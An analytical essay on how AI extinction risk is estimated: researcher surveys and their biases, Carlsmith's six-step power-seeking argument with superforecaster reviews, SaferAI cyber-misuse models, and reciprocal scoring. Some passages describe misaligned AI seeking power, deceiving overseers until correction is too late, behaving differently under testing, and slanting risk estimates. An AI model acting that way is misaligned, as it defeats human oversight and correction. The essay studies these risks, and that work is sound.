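Many researchers seem to work out an answer on the spot and take cues from the question. If they had a settled date in mind, both forms would produce the same one. The numbers in the question are one cue, because someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these are the sensible periods to consider. Grace and colleagues similarly conclude that when seemingly unimportant changes to the question move the answers so far, even the aggregate is not an accurate guide.

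The answers are still informative. In 2023, even the question form that produced later dates gave 34 years, sooner than the 37 years from the two forms combined in 2022. AI Impacts has kept nearly all of the wording the same between editions, so I trust the shift towards earlier dates more than any single date. For extinction, even the direction of change differed between the two question formats.

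### Who answers and who doesn't

For the 2023 edition, the team collected about 21,800 names from papers published at the six venues and found email addresses for 92% of them. It first ran a trial with a tenth of the addresses and offered payment to half of that group. That half responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Overall, 15% of the people with working addresses responded.

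A response rate of 15% is about normal for a survey this large. It still leaves 85% of the researchers silent, and the worry is that people who fear AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. The 2024 rate of 10% leaves more room for this. (Counting failed addresses, as the 2024 figure appears to, the 2023 rate was 14%.)

The team tried to prevent such a bias by sending a vague invitation, which said that the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier editions, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey covered risk. In 2022 AI Impacts varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Response rates didn't differ systematically, although Grace says that this wasn't a careful experiment.

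Few respondents gave up when they reached the extinction questions. About 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that the median would still have been 5% in a worst case where the least worried 5% left early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question.

People who never started the survey are harder to study. The team took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up what it could about them. Compared with the average invitee, researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Most of these traits were only weakly related to opinions about AI. For example, the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 5% among both academics and industry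 researchers. But it was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% for Europe and North America, so underrepresenting the Asian-educated group would lower the overall figure.

AI Impacts' best evidence that committed campaigners didn't create the 5% median comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10% said "a great deal". Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9%. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote their views on it.

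This doesn't account for researchers who decline to take part because they think such questions are silly or harmful. AI Impacts gave non-respondents to the 2024 survey a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded. Twelve people used it, and two said one of their reasons was to prevent what they expected such research to lead to. Twelve people out of many thousands are too few to show how common that attitude is.

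The attitude would not have to be very common to matter, either. On the question about five outcomes, 58% of the 2023 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the figure among non-respondents were below about 49%, the median for the whole group would fall under 5%. For 2024, a gap of one or two points between respondents and non-respondents would take the median for the three extinction versions below 10%. The exact medians are therefore fragile. The broader finding that concern about extinction is not rare in the field is much safer, because non-respondents would have to differ greatly from respondents to overturn it.

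According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues used to select invitees. These researchers are closest to the most advanced systems. Even a perfect response rate wouldn't have added those who don't publish at the venues, because they weren't invited.

### The critics and the reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question and points to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to human existence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to the movement, funded the 2023 survey. Critics of effective altruism say that speculation about the far future draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination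 and loss of privacy.

Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone. She says much of it was spent on paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. On framing, she points out that half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule before any mention of extinction. Neither reply fully answers the complaint that asking about extinction makes it seem a more serious possibility. The survey could test this by asking some people an open question first.

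In another survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts criticises that survey for its 4% response rate and for apparently discarding a fifth of the completed answers. Even if the 3% is right, it is compatible with a median estimate of 10%. A person can think that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation's control over its future and still name something else as their main concern, although that would be a little strange.

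Other critics say that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the future, so the public learns very little from their probabilities. Grace and colleagues concede much of this. Their respondents are experts in building AI, with no known skill at forecasting, and they disagree so widely that most of them must be badly wrong. Grace replies that policy already relies on guesses about the future, usually unstated, and that many people used to say that nobody in AI took the danger seriously. The survey refutes that claim, and I think this is the strongest use of the data because it doesn't require the probabilities to be accurate.

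Grace also admits that she can't tell from the answers how much of the probability is for extinction itself, because the questions combine it with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which billions of people are alive but no longer in charge. Some respondents wrote comments about outcomes of that kind, and she thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. A headline that gives 5% or 10% as the risk of extinction therefore overstates what the respondents said.

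### Samples selected for concern

In February 2026, the organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security surveyed a much smaller group. They had invited leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and in the wider effort to prevent existential catastrophe, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers made public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. At least half gave a probability of 25% or more, compared with 26% of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey.

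Both questions cover more than extinction, but the summit's has a deadline and, as reported, doesn't name AI as the cause. The answers were also collected more than a year apart, during rapid progress in AI. Selection probably matters more than the wording or the timing. People who think the danger is large are more likely to make a career of reducing it and to attend a summit about it, so one would expect a high median from this group whatever the true risk is. The published answers are also limited to people who consented to publication.

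Selection by interest in the subject, without any expertise, can produce even higher estimates. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about twice the summit leaders' median, and the mean was 50.5%. The comparison is rough because the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and the organisers had added a remark about AI development going on "unimpeded".

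AI Impacts' respondents chose their field, though they didn't choose their survey in this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That optimism could lead them to predict earlier dates, and researchers who thought the work was likely to end in disaster might have left the field or never entered it. A pool of published AI authors could therefore understate the danger for the same reason that a pool of safety leaders could overstate it. Surveying more people from either pool would not correct the bias.

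## Splitting the risk into steps: Carlsmith's argument and later AI risk models

The researchers who answered AI Impacts gave their probability of extinction as a single number, without setting out how extinction would come about. The alternative is decomposition. A forecaster breaks the event into steps, estimates the chance of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. For three steps,

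P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Nuclear engineers have split risks into steps since at least 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study calculated the probability of a catastrophic accident from the probabilities of smaller failures.

### Six premises and their product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, applied the method to AI. He split one route to disaster by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the previous ones were true.

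1. Timelines (65%): it will become possible and affordable to build what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. Incentives (80%): there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
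4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Disempowerment (40%): this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

The product is 0.051, or about 5%. Like the AI Impacts figures, it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises.

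Small changes to the steps make a big difference to their product. Raising all six probabilities by ten percentage points, capping the last at 100%, increases the product from 5.1% to 12.7%, while lowering them all by ten points reduces it to 1.6%. Few people could say whether they are 65% or 75% confident of something about 2070, but six such differences compound. The effect is greater for unlikely steps. Raising one step from 40% to 50% multiplies the product by 1.25, while raising it from 5% to 15% triples the product. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the steps, he got products from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what considerations he had in mind.

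### What other people gave for the same steps

Twelve reviewers, mostly philosophers and people who work on AI risk, gave their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest, more than 77%.

Open Philanthropy also backed a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, for a review by superforecasters. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, worked through the premises individually. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the medians of all participants' latest forecasts as of May 2023.

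All the columns below except Carlsmith's show medians. A few reviewers skipped or merged premises, so the reviewers' medians come from 10 to 12 answers each.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
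| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 8.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability stated | 5% | about 3% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their final medians imply a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, compared with 21% for his figures. They were less pessimistic about what would happen after deployment, especially about whether failures causing a trillion dollars of damage would grow into disempowerment. They gave this a 5% chance, while Carlsmith gave it 40% and the reviewers' median was 50%. Replacing the superforecasters' medians for the last two premises with Carlsmith's figures would raise the product of all their estimates from 0.2% to 4%.

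The main question is therefore whether people would regain control after some very costly failures. Carlsmith thinks such failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to cut back on nuclear power. But AI capabilities might advance too fast for this, companies that took precautions might lose ground to those that didn't, and a misaligned system might behave well until people had little chance of correcting it. Among the reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave disempowerment a probability of 20% because he expected correction to be relatively easy unless capabilities jumped suddenly or AI systems kept up a coordinated deception. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it 95% because he saw many ways the world might never get a suitable warning, and doubted that it would respond adequately to one.

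Carlsmith and the superforecasters may differ on the last premise for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. Carlsmith regards that premise as substantially a question of ethics, since two people could expect the same events and disagree about whether they would ruin humanity's prospects. Multiplying the probabilities of the other premises gives 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, which is still about a tenfold gap. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their numbers, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and partly because their record on long-range questions is less proven.

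All these forecasts are at least three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. This most directly affects the timelines premise, but raising its probability to 100% would increase Carlsmith's product only to 7.9% and the superforecasters' to less than 0.3%.

### Whether the direct estimates matched the products

The survey asked for an overall probability as well as a probability for each of the six steps. Seventeen of the original 21 superforecasters gave answers that allow a comparison, and for 13 of them the overall figure roughly equals the product of their own steps. The same is true of eight of the nine reviewers who gave a probability for every step. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who gives an overall figure of 0.000002% has almost certainly multiplied the steps instead of judging the overall risk separately.

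People's overall estimates sometimes differed greatly from the product of their steps. One superforecaster's steps multiply to 0.007%, but that person gave 5% overall. Another's multiply to 0.4%, with an overall estimate of 15%. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, and he gave 65% overall. Only one superforecaster's overall estimate was clearly lower than the product, at 12% compared with 16%.

The group figures are harder to reconcile. Between September and May, the product of the superforecasters' medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while their median overall probability rose from 0.3% to 1%. Some of this could be due to the newcomers. It is also partly arithmetic, because the medians for the steps need not multiply to the median for the whole. The product of the medians is about three times the median overall probability for the reviewers, and a fifth of it for the superforecasters in May.

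Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI with the full range of human abilities. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these two probabilities gives 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six steps, though some of that risk falls after 2070.

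### Does multiplying drive the answer down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, calls the suspected error the "multiple stage fallacy". He argues that almost anything can look improbable if someone divides it into enough steps.

Carlsmith's six premises describe only one route to catastrophe. A company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, and either could end in disaster even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, put the six-premise route at 30% and existential catastrophe involving AI by any route at 35 to 40%.

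People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step cannot give a six-step argument more than about 53%, or a ten-step argument more than about 35%, however certain they are of the conclusion.

The most serious difficulty is that forecasters may not fully assume the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose it is equally likely that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 30% chance. Before anything happens, each step has a 60% chance, and a forecaster who writes 60% six times gets a 4.7% chance of all six happening. But each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the probabilities of the later steps should rise to 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. The correct chance of all six is 26.6%, nearly six times as high.

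Carlsmith concedes that all of this can happen, but replies that forecasting the conclusion directly, or using very few premises, can hide how many things have to go wrong. The conjunction fallacy in the AI Impacts answers gives this reply some support, since those respondents forecast the conclusion directly. Multiplying can also make an estimate too high if the forecaster overlooks how one step makes a later one less likely. For example, a trillion dollars of damage might provoke a worldwide crackdown that makes disempowerment less likely.

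The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome the forecaster splits up. Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If six things must go right, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 53%. A forecaster who is reluctant to write 99% for any step will then underestimate the chance of survival. Soares split catastrophe into three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to his estimate of 77%.

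Carlsmith tried a three-premise version of his own argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this doesn't remove much of the possible bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to a six-step, three-step or direct question and compare their answers.

So there is little reason to trust a product of step probabilities more than a direct guess. Having both is most useful when they differ, because the forecaster then has to work out which one to change. A stronger reason to split the risk into steps is that it shows where people disagree. The overall estimates alone, 1% and 5%, would not have shown that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about alignment and much less worried about recovery. Later projects looked for disagreements in related ways, using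 conditional trees in 2023 and forecasts conditional on scenarios in 2026.

### Elicited steps in models of cyber attacks

A cyber attack also needs a chain of steps to succeed, and past attacks provide at least some data. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has used both to build quantitative models of AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies it in nine models of different attacks.

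The modellers first use historical data to set a baseline for an attack without AI help. Experts then estimate how much AI would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the harm from a successful attack. The modellers fit a probability distribution to the estimates for each step and draw from the distributions many times to get a range for the expected damage per year.

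Suppose that 100 groups each make ten attacks a year, that each attack must get through three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and that a successful attack costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.5³ × $1 million, or $125 million a year. If AI raises each of the six numbers by a fifth, the damage roughly triples, to $373 million. The compounding that could make Carlsmith's answer too low can also turn slightly high estimates of AI's effect on each number into a very large estimate of its effect on total damage.

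The experts use benchmarks to estimate that effect. SaferAI mainly uses Cybench, a set of hacking competition exercises, and BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws. The experts treat certain benchmark tasks as the limit of what a hypothetical AI model can do, and estimate how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with its help. The modellers can then use a real model's score to choose the estimate that applies to it. An early pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), started from a 25% chance of success without a language model. It concluded that the models of the time raised the chance slightly and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would give attackers meaningful help.

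Converting a benchmark score into a probability still requires judgment. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at SaferAI, report on a workshop of 22 experts. They consider benchmarks insufficient for this purpose because a score can show that a model has a capability, but not how likely or harmful its use would be in practice. Scores also become less informative as models approach the maximum, and some models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

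The two main objections to Carlsmith's multiplication apply here too. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat their parameters as independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modelling such links takes a lot of work, since ten parameters have 45 pairs, and the workshop saw this as a reason to use fewer parameters. Leaving the links out tends to lower the estimated probability of very high values, as it did when the glaciologists' analysts treated the three ice sheets as independent.

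The other shared problem is that the models leave out some routes to harm. Nine models cannot cover every kind of cyber attack, so participants thought that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound cannot show that a system is safe enough to release, but it can help a government decide which defence to pay for first, because two models that disagree tenfold about total damage may still rank the defences in the same order.

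### Language models in place of experts

Few people know both cyber security and AI well enough to supply all these estimates. The workshop considered superforecasters as a partial substitute but left open whether they could judge something as technical as AI's effect on one step of an attack. SaferAI has also tried using language models to produce estimates. Murray and colleagues give a model the profile of a particular kind of security expert, ask it for an estimate with reasons, repeat this with other profiles and pool the answers.

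They describe four tests of the method. The first checked whether the model could predict from a Cybench task's description how long the first human team took to solve it. The second checked whether its estimates of AI's effect rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. The third varied the attacker's skill and the target's defences to see whether the estimates moved in the right direction. The fourth compared the trends with those of human experts.

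A model could pass all of these and still be badly wrong about the size of the risk. When Barrett and colleagues compared the two kinds of expert on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses, the humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The humans' distribution was also so skewed that its mean was higher than three-quarters of the results. Modest disagreements at each step can produce a tenfold gap. If the humans' figures were 26% higher on each of ten parameters that are multiplied together, their total would be about ten times as large.

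A high correlation between two sets of estimates doesn't show that they are close in size, since they correlate perfectly even if one is always a tenth of the other. Workshop participants found it promising that language models' risk estimates had correlated highly with those of human experts in recent work. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models' answers on cyber risk are coherent and plausible in direction, but that nobody has yet shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. Comparing them with human answers doesn't establish their accuracy, because groups of human experts also differ from one another.

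Another reason repeated answers from one language model are a poor substitute for a panel is that they all draw on the same training data. Giving the model different profiles may vary its answers, but they probably still share many of the same errors, which averaging cannot remove.

Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the estimators use the same kind of technology as the systems whose dangers they estimate. More capable models might recognise such an exercise and slant their answers. For cyber attacks, analysts can compare at least some parts of an estimate with incident records, though those records are poor. There are no such records for the loss of control that Carlsmith described, and no agreed catalogue of steps like the one security researchers keep for hacking.

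## Paying forecasters to predict one another

AI Impacts paid its respondents the same $50 whatever they answered. Rewarding accurate forecasts of extinction is difficult because a forecaster who bets on extinction can never collect. Suppose a contract costs $1 and pays $100 if humanity dies out by 2100. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects an average payout of $10, but she would be dead whenever the contract paid. The contract is worthless to her at any probability, so its price carries no information about the risk.

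Proper scoring rules fail to reward honest forecasts of extinction because nobody would be left to pay if it happened. If a forecaster believes the risk is p and reports q, the only part of her expected logarithmic score that can affect her pay is (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0, whatever p is. She also does best under the Brier score by reporting zero.

The two sides could reverse the bet, so that a sceptic pays a pessimist now and the pessimist repays a larger sum in 2100 if people are still around. But the terms would then depend mostly on interest. At 3% a year, $100 grows to about $890 by 2100. A pessimist who sees a 10% risk of extinction could offer about $990, but raising the annual interest rate by 0.15 percentage points would increase the repayment by the same amount.

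If people survive a disaster, forecasters who predicted it can still be rewarded, but on questions that resolve in 2100 they get no feedback in time to learn from it. Karger and colleagues' 2022 plan for extinction-risk tournaments cites earlier work by Tetlock in which accuracy declined fastest among theory-driven experts making five-year forecasts in their own fields. Tetlock attributed this to slow feedback making them feel less accountable.

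### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organiser recruits people with strong records and splits them into two teams that have no contact. Members research the question and share their findings within their team. Each then submits a forecast, knowing that a smaller squared distance from the other team's median earns more money. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both teams have finished, even if the question is about 2100.

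This only helps if predicting the other team leads people to report what they believe. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 Astral Codex Ten blog post, gives the intuition that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the "stable Schelling point". A Schelling point is an answer that people choose without communicating, because each expects the others to choose it.

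But other answers can be stable too. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, nobody gains by switching alone, and the same is true of the other two numbers.

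Three assumptions rule out the lazy solutions. At least one forecaster, Anna, always does the work and reports the result. Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does this, though not necessarily who. Everyone also expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves, which they will do if the prize is worth the effort.

However, this argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. With two teams of 12 and forecasters paid according to their distance from the median, one honest forecaster cannot rule out the lazy solution, because if the other 23 say zero, both medians are zero and all 23 are paid in full. About half of each team would have to answer in good faith to prevent this, and the organisers rely on recruiting people who care about their reputation for accuracy.

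The paper also has a formal model, in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Let θ be the true value, f the forecast and f̄ the average forecast of the others. The forecaster's payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where α is how much she cares about being right, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. Her research gives her an estimate θᵢ that is correct on average and has variance 1/e, so more work makes it more precise. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say:

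f = [α × (her estimate of θ) + π × (her estimate of f̄)] / (α + π).

If a forecaster expects the others to report their own unbiased estimates, her best guess of their average is also her own estimate, θᵢ. Both terms of her payoff then favor reporting θᵢ, so she reports what she believes. A larger prize makes her work harder, because she stands to lose more from an imprecise estimate.

### Where the argument breaks

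Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 5% but expects the other team to say 1%, and the prize matters nine times as much to her as being right. By the same formula, her best report is (1 × 5% + 9 × 1%)/10, or 1.4%. If everyone on both teams reasons like this, both medians will be about 1.4%, although every forecaster believes 5%. The organiser would see two independent teams in close agreement, and every forecaster would collect nearly the full prize. A bigger prize, meant to encourage more effort, would pull the reports even further from what people believe.

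A shared mistake is harder to detect because nobody has to misreport anything. If both teams have read the same misleading arguments, they will honestly report the same wrong number. Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters no reason to look for the error, and a forecaster who finds it loses money by being the only one to correct for it.

Karger and colleagues suggest remedies for several ways forecasters could depart from the honest solution. A forecaster who expects the others to be biased should be reassured by the others' strong records. To discourage laziness and collusion, the organiser can require visible contributions and keep the teams anonymous. Forecasters might also leave out information they think the other team lacks, which is less of a problem when teams are large. If each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, a team of 12 has a 28% chance of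 missing it, but a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance. A forecaster who has found the article may as well use it when predicting the larger team.

The method's record on short-run questions is less reassuring for questions about extinction. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a median of 1% for existential catastrophe. Because that figure is public, anyone paid to predict another group of superforecasters could start from it without thinking about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 plan that the method's logic fails if forecasters know the other team's leanings in advance, and that agreement may reflect shared misconceptions.

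### A test on questions with answers

The first experiment in *Reciprocal Scoring* used short-run questions so that the team could check the forecasts. In early June 2021, the team asked 1,479 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, new Covid cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. For each, they gave five percentiles from the 5th to the 95th. The team excluded 195 people for failing attention checks, rushing or giving illogical answers.

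The team randomly assigned participants to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. In one group, the prizes went to the participants whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In another, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group was a control, with winners chosen by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed to come closest to the actual outcomes.

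The table shows squared errors on a scale where the control group's mean is zero and its standard deviation is one. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Median error | Mean error | Median error using all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.18 | −0.61 |
| Scored on superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.51 |
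| Superforecasters, scored on outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, which uses only the middle forecast, the two scored groups did almost equally well, and both clearly beat the control group. When all five percentiles are counted, the group scored on outcomes did somewhat better than the reciprocal group, by a margin that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Scoring on outcomes improved the mean by 0.18 and reciprocal scoring improved it by 0.12, but the sampling error of the gap is about 0.07, so the experiment can't establish whether reciprocal scoring loses no accuracy relative to scoring on outcomes or a large amount.

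The result is good evidence that people will work for a reciprocal prize. The two scored groups spent medians of 41 and 44 minutes on the survey, against 37 for the control group. The result is weaker evidence that people would work out for themselves that honest reporting is the best strategy, because the reciprocal group was told in the instructions that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win.

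The superforecasters in this experiment also had a reason to be right, because they were competing for accuracy on events that would happen within weeks. The people predicting them were therefore predicting forecasts that would soon be checked against what happened. Neither team's forecasts of extinction can be checked that way.

### Two teams forecasting the effects of Covid policies

For the second experiment, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen successful forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Nobody would be able to resolve the questions about policies that the government didn't adopt, because their effects would never be observed.

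Forecasters had to assume that each policy took effect immediately. Without that instruction, they might have predicted more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days of the two weeks and with their teams for the rest. They earned a bonus for making forecasts close to the other team's medians.

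The two teams ranked the policies similarly. For deaths in 2020, the correlation between their rankings was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the teams' pooled forecasts, the largest reduction, 48,000 deaths, came from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. The stay-at-home order was the most effective single policy, with an expected reduction of 27,500 deaths. Later studies support some of the ranking, such as the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but several found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked. The paper suggests that the order in its question was stricter than most American ones.

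The forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked against outcomes, were much too low. For 2020, the pooled median was about 280,000, but the country reported nearly 379,000 deaths, which was above the forecasters' 75th percentile and below their 95th. For 2021, the median was about 110,000 and the 95th percentile was 300,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 deaths by the end of September. These errors show that skilled people can miss by a wide margin under reciprocal scoring. They don't prove that the policy ranking was wrong, since someone can misjudge a pandemic and still know which measures help most.

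Afterwards, 19 forecasters, who had been chosen for accuracy and good faith, completed an anonymous survey about whether they had reported their true beliefs. Twelve said they always had, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by only 15% on average. A common reason for the difference was that they thought their own team's median would predict the other team's well, even if it was wrong. Four people had expected the other team to be biased.

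### The case for using it on extinction

Karger and colleagues nevertheless made reciprocal scoring central to their 2022 plan. They proposed "shadowing" every long-run question by asking forecasters for their own estimate and a prediction of the other team's median. Forecasters might have to wait until 2050 for a score on their own estimate, but their prediction of the median could be scored within days. Karger and colleagues argued that this early score would make people more careful about distant events and less inclined to follow a favourite theory.

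They illustrated the possible benefit by assuming that accuracy after t years equals short-run accuracy multiplied by d^√t, with d set at 0.75 for ordinary scoring and 0.9 for reciprocal scoring. After 25 years, forecasts would keep 24% of their short-run accuracy under ordinary scoring and 59% under reciprocal scoring. They acknowledge in the plan that both values of d are guesses, so the calculation shows what they hope the method can do and isn't evidence that it works.

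The plan also extends the method to judgments that can't be checked against a true answer, such as which forecasting questions are worth asking and which policies would reduce a risk most. It calls such measures a silver standard, to be trusted only if they make estimates less noisy or less biased, or help to predict events that do resolve. This condition is sensible, but meeting it on questions about next year would still leave doubt about whether the measures work for extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring on long-run questions later in 2022.

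The choice of target group matters most where groups disagree. A forecaster should give a low probability of catastrophe from AI if she is paid to predict superforecasters, and a high one if she is paid to predict the leaders at the 2026 safety summit, even if her own view stays the same. Reciprocal scoring can encourage effort and reduce careless answers, but it can't show which of two groups is right.

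### When a forecast of votes became a probability

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger works, published a report from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel that forecasts AI progress. One question described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Respondents predicted what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

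The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning. Likewise, two panelists who expect 30% of the panel to choose a scenario would both answer 30%, even if one is 51% sure of that share and the other is 99% sure.

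A second critic, who writes as titotal, gave an example with a panel of 57. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 49 panelists to call progress rapid if it happens and 13 to call it rapid if it doesn't. Her best prediction of how many will call it rapid depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, it is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 panelists (37%). Under absolute error, it is the median, 13 panelists (23%).

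The second answer equals her probability only by coincidence. If she had the same expectations about votes but different probabilities of rapid progress, her best answers would be as follows.

| Her probability of rapid progress | Best answer under squared error | Best answer under absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 29% | 23% |
| 23% | 37% | 23% |
| 40% | 48% | 23% |
| 60% | 61% | 86% |

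According to titotal, the panel scored forecasts by squared error. Under that rule, a forecaster who expected this voting pattern and answered 23% would see no chance of rapid progress. An answer can also understate the forecaster's probability. If she expected only 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it came, and nobody to see it otherwise, 23% would imply a probability of 38%.

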